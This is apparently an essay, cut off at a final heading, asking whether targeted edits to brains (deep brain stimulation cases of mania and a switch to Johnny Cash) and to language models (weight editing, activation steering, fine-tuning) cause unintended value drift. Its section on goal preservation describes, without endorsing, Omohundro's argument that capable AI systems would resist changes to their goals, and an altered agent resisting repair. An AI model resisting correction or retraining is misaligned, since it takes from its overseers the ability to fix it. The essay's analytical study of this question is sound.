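# Do targeted edits to a mind preserve its values? Evidence from brain stimulation and language models

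## Targeted edits, values, and the ways values can seem to change

A targeted edit changes part of a brain or an artificial neural network in order to alter one stated thing. For example, surgeons implant an electrode in the brain of a person with Parkinson's disease to reduce a tremor. Engineers change some of the numbers inside a language model to correct a fact, or train the model on a batch of examples to teach it a skill. Brains and networks are both densely connected, so an edit often changes more than its target, and any unintended change is a side effect. Some side effects may alter a mind's values, which are the things it is stably disposed to pursue, protect or weigh in its choices. Value drift is a lasting change in values that nobody intended.

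Whether targeted edits cause value drift is mostly an empirical question, but it is easy to get wrong even before gathering evidence, because many changes in behaviour only look like changes in values.

### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a surgeon implants electrodes deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a pulse generator, usually below the collarbone. Each electrode usually has four contacts, the points that can deliver current, according to *Clinical Utility of GBA Genotyping Prior to Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review for clinicians. The generator sends pulses continuously, typically 100 to 160 a second (*Advances in therapeutic hybrid neuromodulation for Parkinson's disease*). Clinicians can adjust the settings after surgery or switch the device off. The US Food and Drug Administration approved DBS for essential tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's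 disease in 2002. Obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) is the only psychiatric condition for which it has allowed the treatment (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, 2025, *Deep Brain Stimulation*).

Nobody knows exactly why deep brain stimulation (DBS) works. In Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. In these patients, an electrical rhythm called the beta rhythm is too strong there and in the cortex that controls movement. Stimulation weakens this rhythm, and *Clinical utility of evoked potentials for programming subthalamic deep brain stimulation* links the weakening to better movement, especially less slowness. Sremic and colleagues describe DBS as reversible because it does not intentionally destroy tissue, but they also list long-term reorganisation of neurons among its effects, so switching off the current may not undo everything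 it changed.

When DBS treats movement, it edits ability. The patient already wants to walk across the room or hold a cup, and the current is meant to make that possible. *10-year clinical outcomes of subthalamic nucleus versus pallidal deep brain stimulation* (Ostrem, Luo and colleagues, 2026) followed 156 patients from an American trial. In the group with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, daily hours of good movement, as recorded in patients' diaries, rose from 7.0 before surgery to 12.3 two years after it. After ten years the figure was still 11.1, but only 28 of the group's 70 patients remained in the data, and the people who entered the long follow-up had started out younger and healthier than the trial's average. Average depression scores hardly changed in the first two years.

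That study did not measure values. But with five extra hours of good movement a day, someone who had given up gardening might take it up again, or go out instead of staying in with a spouse. The spouse could easily see this as a change in priorities, when the patient may have had the same priorities all along and been unable to act on them.

The anatomy gives a reason to suspect more than that. *Architecture of the subthalamic nucleus* (Prasad and Wallén-Mackenzie, 2024) reports that most imaging studies put the volume of the nucleus at 50 to 80 cubic millimetres, about the size of a cube four millimetres on a side. Anatomists have long distinguished regions within it for movement, thought and emotion, though the regions overlap and researchers still dispute how many there are. Stimulating the front inner part can cause hypomania (raised mood and energy, milder than full mania), and surgeons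 target this same part to treat severe OCD. *Mapping dysfunctional circuits in the frontal cortex using deep brain stimulation* found a similar layout from patients' results. The best spots for treating dystonia (a disorder of muscle contraction), Tourette syndrome, Parkinson's disease and OCD lie in that order from the back outer part of the nucleus to the front inner part. So an edit to movement and an edit to mood or compulsion can be only a few millimetres apart.

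### Three ways to edit a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. To write a reply, the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. It converts the text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers, each transforming the lists it gets from the layer before. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does with its input. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a policy paper on openly released models, describes the weights as capturing what the model has learned. The activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular text, and they are different for every text.

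Model editing rewrites selected weights directly, usually to change a stored fact. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights W, and that the input k stands for "the Eiffel Tower". The output Wk then helps to produce the word "Paris". An engineer who wants "Rome" works out the output r that would produce it, and adds a correction to the grid so that k now gives r. The simplest correction that does this shifts the output for any other input x by

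(r − Wk) × (k·x)/(k·k),

where k·x measures how far the two inputs overlap. For x = k the shift is exactly the intended one. For an input with no overlap it is zero. For everything in between, some of the edit leaks through, in proportion to the overlap. Practical methods choose the correction more cleverly, so as to disturb common inputs less, but the formula shows why a rewrite aimed at one fact can move others.

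Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The engineer finds a direction in the activations associated with some behaviour, for instance by averaging the activations on texts that show the behaviour and subtracting the average on texts that don't. The program then adds a multiple of that direction, so h becomes h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it. Every later layer computes from the changed activations, whatever the text is about. Of the three methods, this is the most like DBS, because someone sets the strength from outside and the edit lasts only while it is switched on.

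Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples. For each example, a training program measures how unlikely the model makes the desired answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that answer more likely, and repeats this many times. The engineer chooses the examples, but the procedure determines which weights change and by how much, so an edit with a narrow purpose may change a large part of the network. The method is also common. The law-blog post *AI Safety* (2026) quotes the second International AI Safety Report as finding that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including refining a model for specific tasks.

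### What counts as a value

Suppose a woman has visited an old friend every Sunday for years, and then she stops. She may still care about the friend but be too depressed to leave the house. She may wrongly believe that the friend has moved away or doesn't want to see her. Her car may have broken down, or her knees may be too bad for the trip. Or she may no longer care about the friend. Any of these could end the visits, but only the last is a change in her values. The others are changes in mood, belief and ability.

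The four readings differ in what would happen if something else changed. Under the first three, she would start visiting again if her depression ended, her false belief were corrected or someone gave her a lift, respectively. Under the fourth, she wouldn't, or she would do so for some other reason, such as guilt. A single changed choice is therefore weak evidence about values. A pattern of choices that holds across circumstances is stronger evidence, which is why the definition includes the word "stably".

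Tastes also differ from values. A taste is a like or dislike for some kind of thing, and people can usually change one without reordering what they protect or make sacrifices for. If the woman stops liking the card game that she and her friend always played, she can suggest another, and she probably won't feel that anything important has happened to her. The border between tastes and values isn't sharp, since a musician's taste in music may be close to the centre of her life. Means can also look like ends. If the woman telephones on Sundays instead of visiting, she has changed how she keeps up the friendship, but she values it as much as before.

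Some states are hard to sort this way, including apathy after DBS. Sremic and colleagues report that apathy may increase after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, even though depression generally falls. A person who isn't sad, holds no false beliefs and can walk well, but still doesn't bother to visit, comes close to fitting the fourth reading. Whether to call this a symptom or a loss of values depends a lot on how long it lasts and whether the person minds it.

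Asking her helps less than one might hope. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then explained their choice with the photograph in hand. Sometimes the researchers had secretly swapped it for the other one. Few of the men noticed, and the rest gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation doesn't prove a preference, but it tested only snap judgements of taste, and people may not be as easily fooled about their friendships. Self-report also has limits in DBS, where, according to Sremic and colleagues, changes such as impulsivity are often more evident to caregivers than to patients.

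People also have wishes about their wishes. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a man, Ryan, who after a brain injury no longer desires his wife but wishes that he did. Something he values about his marriage seems to have survived, since it makes him regret the loss. Philosophers who debate authenticity, meaning what makes a wish or feeling a person's own, disagree about how much weight to give these wishes about wishes. An edit can remove a desire but leave the person's judgement of it in place, or it can change both. If both change, the person won't object to the loss, which makes the drift harder to detect.

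None of this vocabulary automatically applies to a language model, which may have no experiences at all. But a model's "values" can still mean stable patterns in what it endorses, what it refuses and how it weighs conflicting considerations. For example, a model has such a pattern if it refuses to help forge a prescription regardless of the request's wording or language, but at best a patchy one if it refuses in English and complies in French.

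The four readings have rough counterparts in a language model. If the model starts to help with the forgery after an edit, the edit may have damaged its ability to recognise what the request is for. The edit may instead have planted a false fact, such as that the drug is on open sale, or made the model more agreeable in general, which is the nearest thing to a change of mood. Finally, the model may still identify the request correctly and describe the harm accurately, but give the harm less weight than it used to. That would be a change of values in the sense defined here, whether or not the model has conscious experience.

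### Why a mind might guard its goals

According to a well-known argument, a sufficiently capable mind would protect its own values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), concluding in the abstract that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification. He put it more briefly in a conference talk on the paper: "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility" (transcript, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). Utility here is a number measuring how desirable an outcome is by the agent's own goals.

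The reasoning can be set out in a few lines. Let U be the agent's present utility and U′ the utility it would have after some change to itself. If it keeps U, it will take the course of action a that does best by U. If it switches, it will take the course a′ that does best by U′. Since a is by definition the best available course as measured by U,

expected U from a ≥ expected U from a′.

So the agent can't do better by its present goals if it changes them, and it may do worse. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books but comes to want to burn them, through some mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. The altered agent would work against everything the original valued.

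The inequality depends on the agent foreseeing what the change will do and scoring the future by the goals it has now. An agent that scored the future by whatever goals it would have by then might swap a hard goal for an easy one. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that the argument covers only final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake; subgoals ought to change whenever the agent learns something. The argument also assumes that goals matter only through the actions they lead to, and the known exceptions arise when this assumption fails. An agent may benefit from adopting a self-damaging taste for revenge if others can see it and are deterred. It may drop a part of its goals that takes up a lot of storage and will almost never apply. Or it may have a goal about its goals, such as becoming more compassionate.

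The argument applies only loosely to people. Bostrom observes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. He gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have a child, expecting to love it once it is born.

Even where the argument works, it shows that a system has a reason to keep its goals, not that it is able to keep them. Omohundro acknowledges that a change may alter a system's goals "subtly", and that designers may have buried the goals in an algorithm where the system can't easily read them, so he expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything. Bostrom adds that a mind copied from a human brain could have its values corrupted in the copying or in later enhancement. Muehlhauser and Helm leave open how confident anyone can be that a machine would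 retain its values while it improves itself. A patient with Parkinson's disease is in a weaker position than any of these imagined machines, because the patient can't look up what the subthalamic nucleus contributes to caring about a friend.

The argument concerns an agent that chooses among changes to itself, so it gives still less assurance in DBS and model editing, where somebody else makes the edit. A patient consents to surgery and can ask for a different setting later, so the patient's values have some influence. But consent covers only the intended effect and the risks that the surgeon knows to mention, not unforeseen side effects. An engineer can rewrite a language model's weights without the model taking any part in the decision. The model's other values then depend on how carefully the engineer checks for damage, and the engineer may have checked only whether the model now states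 the edited fact correctly.

The argument also doesn't favour the original goals once an edit has changed them. The book-burning agent has just as much reason to keep its new goal as the book-loving agent had to keep the old one, and it would resist a repair for the same reason. If an edit does change a mind's values, that mind's satisfaction with the result is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

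## A Parkinson's patient who welcomed a mood change that became mania

An Australian man with Parkinson's disease and his wife were both very happy with his deep brain stimulator for nine months after his operation. Then he became manic, and he stayed manic for six weeks after his doctors switched the stimulator off. Mania is a state of raised or irritable mood, with agitation, rapid speech, inflated self-esteem and impulsive behaviour. Mosley, Marsh and colleagues (2018) describe the case in *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* and say they knew of no earlier one like it.

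### Nine good months and a second contact

The man was a 64-year-old factory supervisor who had had Parkinson's disease for five years. His left arm was stiff and trembled, and his movements were slow. Levodopa, the standard drug, helped him move but made him intolerably nauseous, as did the other drugs he tried. He had also had several bouts of mild to moderate depression. The latest came with the Parkinson's disease, and his general practitioner treated it with the antidepressant escitalopram. He had been sociable but had withdrawn from company since the diagnosis. Neither he nor anyone in his family had a history of bipolar disorder.

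Surgeons implanted an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus on each side of his brain. His score on the standard movement examination, where higher is worse, fell from 47 without medication to 12 with stimulation. His mood also changed at once. In an interview six months later he said, "I've never felt depressed and never felt anxious since that day", and added that he now enjoyed mixing with people. A psychiatrist found him talkative and slightly elated at every visit. He denied any new impulsive or addictive behaviour. He admitted that he had become more aggressive in speech and found it hard to control his words when he thought someone was treating him badly, but said, "I think it was always in me."

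He and his wife strongly resisted any further adjustment. He was afraid of sinking back into depression and being unable to pull himself out. She remembered him lying in bed or sitting in front of the television, but now he was "out all day either with friends or fishing". Their resistance was understandable. A sociable man had recovered from depression and gone back to his friends, which doesn't suggest that what he cared about had changed.

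But some symptoms remained on his left side. Nine months after the operation, doctors admitted him to hospital and switched on a second contact on the right electrode, next to the one already in use. They saw no immediate change in his mental state. A week after he went home, his family called the clinic and said he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to come back for an adjustment. Police then apprehended him for dangerous driving, and the doctors who assessed him found him floridly manic. He believed that his DBS clinicians were conspiring with senior police officials to damage his reputation. He thought his wife was involved too, and threatened to kill her.

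When the doctors turned the stimulator off, his movement symptoms came back immediately, but the mania and delusions continued. He spent six weeks as an involuntary patient, taking lithium (a mood stabiliser) and quetiapine (an antipsychotic), before he was well enough to leave on lithium alone. He and his family then asked for the stimulation back, and doctors gradually raised it to the level he had been on before the second contact. His movement improved, his good mood returned without the mania, and he went home to his wife. He never accepted that he had been psychiatrically unwell, or that stimulation had anything to do with the episode.

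### How current reaches the limbic part of the nucleus

The subthalamic nucleus has motor, associative and limbic parts, which are involved in movement, thought and emotion. These parts are very close together relative to the size of the electrode. In *Theta Oscillations at Subthalamic Region Predicts Hypomania State After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that the electrode model the Australian surgeons used has contacts 1.5 millimetres long, separated by gaps of 0.5 millimetres. In their own patients, the nucleus measured about 5.3 millimetres along the electrode's path. Switching from one contact to the next therefore moves the centre of stimulation 2 millimetres, more than a third of the way through the nucleus.

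The current also spreads. In the simplest arrangement, called monopolar, one contact is the negative pole and the case of the pulse generator is the positive pole. This activates a roughly spherical region around the contact (Seritan, Spiegel and colleagues, 2021, *Elevated Mood States in Patients With Parkinson's Disease*). If both poles are on the electrode, the field is narrower.

A sphere with a radius of 2.5 millimetres is 5 millimetres across, almost the full length of the nucleus along the electrode's path. A sphere's volume grows with the cube of its radius, so a voltage increase that widens the sphere by a fifth enlarges the stimulated volume by nearly three quarters. A doctor who raises the voltage to control a persistent tremor can easily push current into the neighbouring parts.

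Nobody can see this region in a living patient, so researchers model it. The volume of activated tissue is an estimate of how far the pulses influence nerve tissue around a contact. A detailed model, such as the one in *Patient-specific analysis of the volume of tissue activated during deep brain stimulation*, combines a map of the patient's anatomy, a calculation of the electric field and a prediction of which nerve fibres will respond to it. *Modeling the volume of tissue activated in deep brain stimulation* warns that the resulting volume does not accurately represent what happens at the microscopic scale.

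Mosley and colleagues used a simplified model based on the patient's stimulation settings. They attributed the mania to the right electrode because the mania followed a change there and the left electrode was running at only 1 volt. The contacts on the right electrode are numbered upwards from 8 to 11, and the team worked out the following for three of them.

| Contact | Distance to limbic, associative and motor parts (mm) | Share of limbic part activated | Share of associative part activated | Share of motor part activated |
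|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (used first, then dropped) | 1.92, 1.56, 1.11 | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 (added at nine months) | 0.32, 0.14, 0.06 | 52% | 37% | 17% |
| 11 (in long-term use) | 0.76, 0, 1.48 | 85% | 71% | 13% |

The distances are less exact than they look because the borders come from an atlas fitted to the patient's scans. Still, it seems fairly clear that a treatment intended for the motor part was mostly reaching the other two.

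It is harder to tell from the table why he became manic when he did. He had been on contact 11 for months, which by itself activates more of the limbic part than the contact the doctors added. Mosley and colleagues give no figure for the two together, so the second contact may have activated much more limbic tissue or very little more. The added current may instead have stimulated the same tissue more strongly. It may also have reached the medial forebrain bundle, a dopamine pathway close to the nucleus, which the team didn't model. The early lift in mood is puzzling too, because if it came with the first stimulation, it began on contact 9, which hardly reaches the limbic part.

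### A change of mood recorded on video

A Californian case gives much better evidence that a particular electrode contact can change behaviour, because the doctors changed the settings one at a time while filming. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) describe the case in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*. The patient was a 73-year-old man with electrodes on both sides of his brain. He had no psychiatric history apart from some overuse of his computer and one episode of hallucinations and hypersexuality after an increase in his Parkinson's medication.

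His hand tremor had worsened, so at one visit his doctors adjusted the stimulation on both sides. On the right, they raised a low contact, contact 1, from 2.7 to 3.5 volts. On the left, they had been using only contact 2, at 2.7 volts. They added contact 1 and ran both at 2.5 volts. He had been calm and quiet before the change, but fifteen minutes later he was agitated and talkative. He clapped loudly, kicked and walked backwards during a gait test, and couldn't stop laughing, although he denied feeling euphoric. Lower settings helped in the clinic, but at home he was still impulsive, and in a restaurant he grabbed a waitress. The symptoms went away after a local neurologist turned off contact 1 on the left and lowered the stimulation on the right.

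Two weeks later he came back for the filmed test. At each step he filled in the Immediate Mood Scaler, a questionnaire where higher scores mean a worse mood, and rated his excitement out of ten.

| Setting | Mood score | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 |
| Right contact 1 raised to 3.5 volts | 43 | 3–4 |
| Left contact 1 added at 2.5 volts | −4 | 5 |
| Right contact 1 lowered to 2.8 volts | −3 | 4 |
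| Usual settings restored | 46 | 3 |

When the doctors added the left contact, he felt ecstatic at once. He paced about, squatted in a corner, grabbed a female examiner by the leg and swung his arms as if conducting an orchestra. When they restored the usual settings, he became fairly calm again.

The effect appeared and disappeared with the setting, as it had on earlier occasions with the same contact, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. Coutinho and colleagues don't describe any blinding, so the patient may have known when the setting changed, but expectation is unlikely to have produced such a large swing on one side and almost none on the other.

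Stimulating the right side had little effect on him, although according to the model the current covered similar shares of the limbic and associative parts on both sides. This is a problem for a simple theory in which activating enough of the limbic part raises mood. Coutinho and colleagues suggest that the side of the brain, the pattern of stimulation and personal predisposition may all matter. The pattern differed between the sides because only the right electrode was alternating rapidly between two contacts. Mosley and colleagues traced their patient's mania to the right side, so the danger isn't limited to the left.

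The same team had at first misidentified the cause of this patient's behaviour. He is also the first case in the paper by Seritan and colleagues, which describes only the increase in voltage on the right and attributes his behaviour to that. Coutinho and colleagues acknowledge the earlier belief and say that a closer analysis of all the settings pointed to the left. The mistake was easy to make because two settings changed at the same visit, and nobody would have noticed it without the later test.

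### How often it happens

Seritan and colleagues cite findings that 4 to 15% of patients with stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus develop hypomania or mania, often within three months of surgery. In their own clinic's records, they found elevated mood in 9 of 82 patients (11%), mostly too mild or brief to count as mania or hypomania under standard psychiatric criteria. In the five cases they describe, episodes lasted from half an hour to months.

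*Mania induced by STN-DBS* (Prange, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a French study, followed 111 consecutive patients for a year from surgery, which is a better way to count cases than searching old records. Eighteen patients (16%) developed mania, and 17 of them were men. The team found nothing before surgery that predicted it, including psychiatric history, whereas Seritan and colleagues list addiction and a family history of bipolar disorder among the risk factors. In 15 of the 18, the mania was related to the use of contacts in the lower inner part of the nucleus, and the team concluded that stimulation of the limbic part is the main cause. Doctors moved the stimulation upwards, and 12 of the 18 recovered within a month. But the doctors also reduced dopamine drugs and gave 12 patients the antipsychotic clozapine, so we can't attribute the recoveries to the change of contact alone.

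Chen and colleagues found a higher rate when doctors tested every contact one month after surgery, raising the voltage in steps up to 3.5 volts. Of 70 patients, 22 (31%) became hypomanic within a minute. Several burst into laughter, one invited the doctors to a meal and displayed his collection of ancient coins, and another showed off his stock-trading records. All of them recovered soon after the current was turned off. The 31% includes everyone who became briefly hypomanic when any contact was tested, so it is naturally higher than the share of patients who become manic in daily life.

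The study also complicates the limbic explanation. Chen and colleagues could locate 12 of the 24 contacts that caused hypomania. Two were in the motor part of the nucleus and four didn't touch the nucleus, while only three lay on a border of the limbic part. Current may have spread to the limbic part from any of them, but this evidence suggests that a contact's position is at best a rough guide to whether it will cause hypomania. Doctors chose 13 of the 24 contacts for long-term treatment, largely because they worked best for movement, so a patient can't always avoid the effect on mood without giving up some of the benefit for movement.

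These series are better evidence about risk than any number of individual case reports. Lellis, Herbas and da Silva (2024) searched ten years of literature for *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* and found only 11 eligible studies, six of them case reports. Doctors write up the patients who surprise them, so case reports can show that something happens but not how often. They also seldom rule out other causes. In *Psychotic Symptoms Following Subthalamic DBS in Parkinson's Disease*, Abdollahifard, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out that the disease and its drugs can cause psychosis by themselves, that some patients have become psychotic before stimulation began, and that explanations drawn from case reports have been mostly speculative. One patient in the paper by Seritan and colleagues was disinhibited two days after surgery, almost three weeks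 before his stimulation began.

For the Australian patient, the nine-month gap makes the operation itself an unlikely trigger of the mania, and the timing suggests that the second contact caused it. Nobody switched that contact on again to see whether the mania would return, because no ethics committee would have allowed it. The evidence implicating the contact is therefore good, but weaker than the evidence implicating the left contact in the Californian patient.

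### Why the mania outlasted the current

In the Australian patient, the intended effect disappeared at once and the side effect continued for weeks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the hypomania faded soon after the current stopped and the improvement in movement lasted longer. An obvious difference is that their patients had received stimulation for a few minutes at a time, while he had been receiving it for nine months.

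Mosley and colleagues suggest that the circuits had adapted. Other studies have found that stimulation disconnects the nucleus from a network in the cortex that holds back responses, and Mosley's group thinks a lasting disconnection could keep mood raised after the current stops. On this view, the mild elation of the first nine months was an early stage of the same process. According to *Confirmation of functional zones within the human subthalamic nucleus*, laughter and crying can appear as soon as limbic stimulation starts, but some changes in mood emerge only after more than 12 hours. That would fit the delay between the second contact and the telephone call from the patient's family.

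Another possibility is that the stimulation only triggered the episode, and that mania can sustain itself for weeks once it starts, whatever the trigger. Antidepressants can also bring on hypomania in people prone to it, as Seritan and colleagues note, and this man had been taking one before surgery. Mosley and colleagues don't say whether he was still taking it. They do say that he received no oral dopamine drugs in hospital, so those can't have kept the mania going.

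His recovery doesn't settle the question, because he was taking lithium and quetiapine during those weeks. He was also taking lithium when the stimulation returned to its earlier level without trouble.

The six weeks matter for working out what an edit has done. If a change in behaviour comes and goes with the setting, as it did in California, the setting almost certainly caused it. But the setting may still have caused a change that doesn't follow it so closely. Someone who judged only by what happened when the Australian patient's stimulator went off would have wrongly concluded that the stimulator had nothing to do with his mania.

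### Changed values or lost control?

Neither team measured its patient's values, so any argument about whether those values changed has to rest on what the two men did and said. Mania might change what a person cares about, so that the thrill of a bet matters more to him than his savings or his marriage. Or he might care about the same things as before but lose the ability to stop himself acting on passing urges.

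The Californian patient described "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do". Coutinho and colleagues call his behaviour ego-dystonic, meaning that it conflicted with how he saw himself or wanted to be. He still objected to the behaviour during stimulation, but not strongly enough to prevent it. That looks much more like a loss of control than a change of values, though it isn't purely a loss of control, since he says he did want to do these things. The stimulation may have created those wants, strengthened them, or only removed the restraint on wants he already had, and we can't tell which from one remark.

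The Australian patient reported no such conflict while he was manic, but mood, belief and weak control can account for most of what he did. He turned on his wife while he had the delusion that she was plotting against him. The gambling and reckless driving are typical of mania. When the episode ended he went home to her, and Mosley and colleagues mention no further gambling. A value here means a stable disposition, so a preoccupation that ends with an illness isn't one. His sharper speech during the nine good months lasted longer, but he described that too as difficulty controlling his words.

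Seritan and colleagues describe a similar case, a patient they call Mr. E. As his stimulation increased, he began to spend 10 to 12 hours a day researching Parkinson's disease online, convinced that he was going to "solve the problem of PD". His conviction rested on an inflated belief in his own powers, although to an observer he might have seemed to have found a cause to live for. His elevated mood resolved when doctors changed how the current was delivered and reduced it to 2.5 milliamps, but it came back when he turned the current up himself.

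Research on decision-making gives some indirect support to the idea that stimulation mostly weakens control. According to the review *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, computational models suggest that subthalamic stimulation mainly makes people respond faster, while dopamine drugs alter how they weigh rewards and risks.

Lost control is probably the better explanation of both men's behaviour, but it leaves out the Australian patient's lack of insight. Most of the patients in the tests by Chen and colleagues also didn't realise that anything was unusual, though doctors and caregivers did. Only three described an inner urge to act out. Their hypomania ended within minutes, so failing to notice it did little harm. The Australian patient refused to come in for the adjustment that might have helped him, and his family had to raise the alarm. After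 he recovered, he still didn't believe that he had been ill. His values may have been intact, but this false belief affected what he could reasonably decide, because when he asked for the stimulator back he wasn't counting mania among its risks. His family, who had lived through the episode, also asked for it back.

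## A patient whose taste in music depended on the stimulator

In *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*, Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) describe Mr. B., a patient in Amsterdam who had preferred the Rolling Stones for decades. After surgeons implanted a stimulator to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder, he became devoted to Johnny Cash. Whenever the stimulator stopped, he went back to his old records.

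### From the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash

Mr. B. was 59 and had had OCD for 46 years. People with OCD have recurring, unwanted thoughts that make them anxious (obsessions) and feel driven to repeat certain acts to relieve the anxiety (compulsions). Mr. B. feared uncertainty and anything illogical, constantly sought reassurance, and hoarded. Drugs and cognitive behavioural therapy hadn't helped enough. He scored 33 out of 40 on the Yale–Brown scale, the standard measure of OCD severity.

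In December 2006, surgeons implanted an electrode on each side of his brain in the nucleus accumbens, a small region of the reward circuit. Its neurons become more active, and it receives more of the chemical messenger dopamine, when a person expects or gets something good, such as food or money. It also responds to music. *Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes an experiment in which people could spend money on clips of unfamiliar songs. Activity in the reward regions, mainly the accumbens, tracked how much they were willing to pay.

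Within six weeks Mr. B. was less anxious, and for the first time in years he could put off a compulsion. His therapists then added more behavioural therapy. Six months after surgery his score was down to 8, which counts as mild, and he had almost no symptoms of anxiety or depression. He felt confident, calm and assertive, and called himself "Mr. B. II".

At about that time he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. He especially liked the fuller voice of the older Cash. He walked up and down the room as the songs played, feeling like the hero of a film. He stopped playing his old favourites, which were the Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. But when the stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash, apparently without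 deciding to, and played the old favourites again.

### What switching off and on can prove

Mr. B. liked the Rolling Stones before surgery and Johnny Cash six months later. This change alone doesn't show that the current altered his taste, because in the meantime he had also largely recovered from an illness that began in his teens, had more therapy, and come across a particular song. Any of these might have given him a new favourite singer.

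Switching the current off removes one possible cause and leaves most of the others in place. When his battery was flat, Mr. B. had still heard "Ring of Fire", been through therapy and bought the CDs. If those things had been enough to explain his devotion to Cash, it should have continued. The argument is stronger if the pattern repeats. If his choice of record had an even chance of matching the state of the stimulator by luck, it would match at six switches in a row only once in 64 times. But Mantione and colleagues don't say how often the stimulators stopped, or for how long, so nobody can calculate the odds in his case.

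An on-off comparison can miss effects that outlast the stimulation, such as the Australian patient's mania. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose stimulator battery ran out without anyone noticing and who stayed free of OCD symptoms for another year.

Mr. B.'s case was a poor test. The interruptions were accidents, so nobody planned what to record, and he could find out that his stimulator was off. He told his doctors that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS", and that belief might well have led him to switch to the Rolling Stones when he learned that his battery was flat. If he switched before he knew, the accident was nearly as good as a blinded trial, but it is unclear from the report which came first. We also can't tell from one patient how often stimulation has such an effect.

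A blinded test of Mr. B.'s taste in music was feasible. *Deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens for treatment-refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Denys, Mantione and colleagues, 2010) had already reported a double-blind trial in which 14 patients received two-week periods of real and sham stimulation in random order. Their symptom scores were on average 8.3 points, or 25%, better with real stimulation. Researchers could have noted which records Mr. B. played during similar periods, although he might have guessed the setting from his symptoms.

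Changes in Mr. B.'s symptoms could also have affected what he wanted to hear. In *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters*, de Koning, Figee and colleagues (2016) switched off the stimulators of 15 patients at the same hospital for a week. The average Yale–Brown score rose from 19.7 to 28.6, and anxiety and depression scores nearly doubled. Half an hour after the stimulators were switched back on, the patients rated their obsessions, compulsions, anxiety and low mood as roughly half as bad. They knew when the current was on, so expectation may have contributed. Still, Mr. B.'s anxiety and low mood probably also returned when his battery ran down. The on-off pattern is good evidence that the current changed his taste, but it doesn't show how.

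### A compulsion, new confidence or altered reward

Mantione and colleagues consider whether Mr. B. had exchanged his old compulsions for a new one. His behavior somewhat resembled a compulsion, since he listened almost exclusively to Cash and, having been a hoarder, bought everything Cash had recorded. But he enjoyed listening, wasn't anxious beforehand and felt no discomfort if someone kept him from it. The interruptions in stimulation also count against this explanation. In the patients de Koning and colleagues studied, turning on the current eased the urge to perform compulsions. Mr. B. was devoted to Cash only while the current was on, so if his devotion was a compulsion, stimulation must have created a new kind.

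Greater confidence is a better explanation. Mr. B. thought of himself as a new man, and Cash's songs made him feel like a hero. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015), where he is called Adrian, he recalls accepting every unpleasant assignment at work because he was afraid of losing his job. After the operation he refused one, and thought of his boss, "I will fire you". Mantione and colleagues cite research linking self-esteem to musical taste, although other personal factors matter more. His confidence may well have fallen when the current stopped, which would fit the return of his old taste. But it is less clear why greater confidence would make him give up the Rolling Stones, whose music also suits a confident listener.

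Mantione and colleagues favour the explanation that stimulation altered reward. The electrodes were in the right place to do this, and he kept enjoying the songs for years, whereas most people tire of a record they play constantly. There is also experimental evidence that the reward circuit affects enjoyment of music. In *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of Reward Signals in Music-Induced Pleasure with TMS*, Mas-Herrero, Dagher and colleagues (2021) applied magnetic pulses over the left prefrontal cortex of 17 people, which indirectly excited or inhibited the circuit. Participants enjoyed pop songs more after excitation and less after inhibition, and the differences were associated with changes in accumbens activity, according to Medical Xpress (2021). *Exploring the Effects of Brain Stimulation on Musical Taste* describes an unsuccessful attempt to influence taste by passing a weak current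 through the scalp over the same part of the brain.

However, if stimulation had simply made music more rewarding, Mr. B. should have enjoyed the Rolling Stones more as well. Mantione and colleagues suggest that it may have changed how his brain responded to particular tones and rhythms, since Cash's rhythm and low voice gripped him. That would explain why he took to one singer, but nobody tested it. He may also have associated music with the state he was in when he came to love it, which was with stimulation for Cash and without it for the Rolling Stones. Researchers could have checked this by introducing him to a new singer while the stimulator was off, then seeing whether he lost interest when it was turned back on.

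### Is a taste a value?

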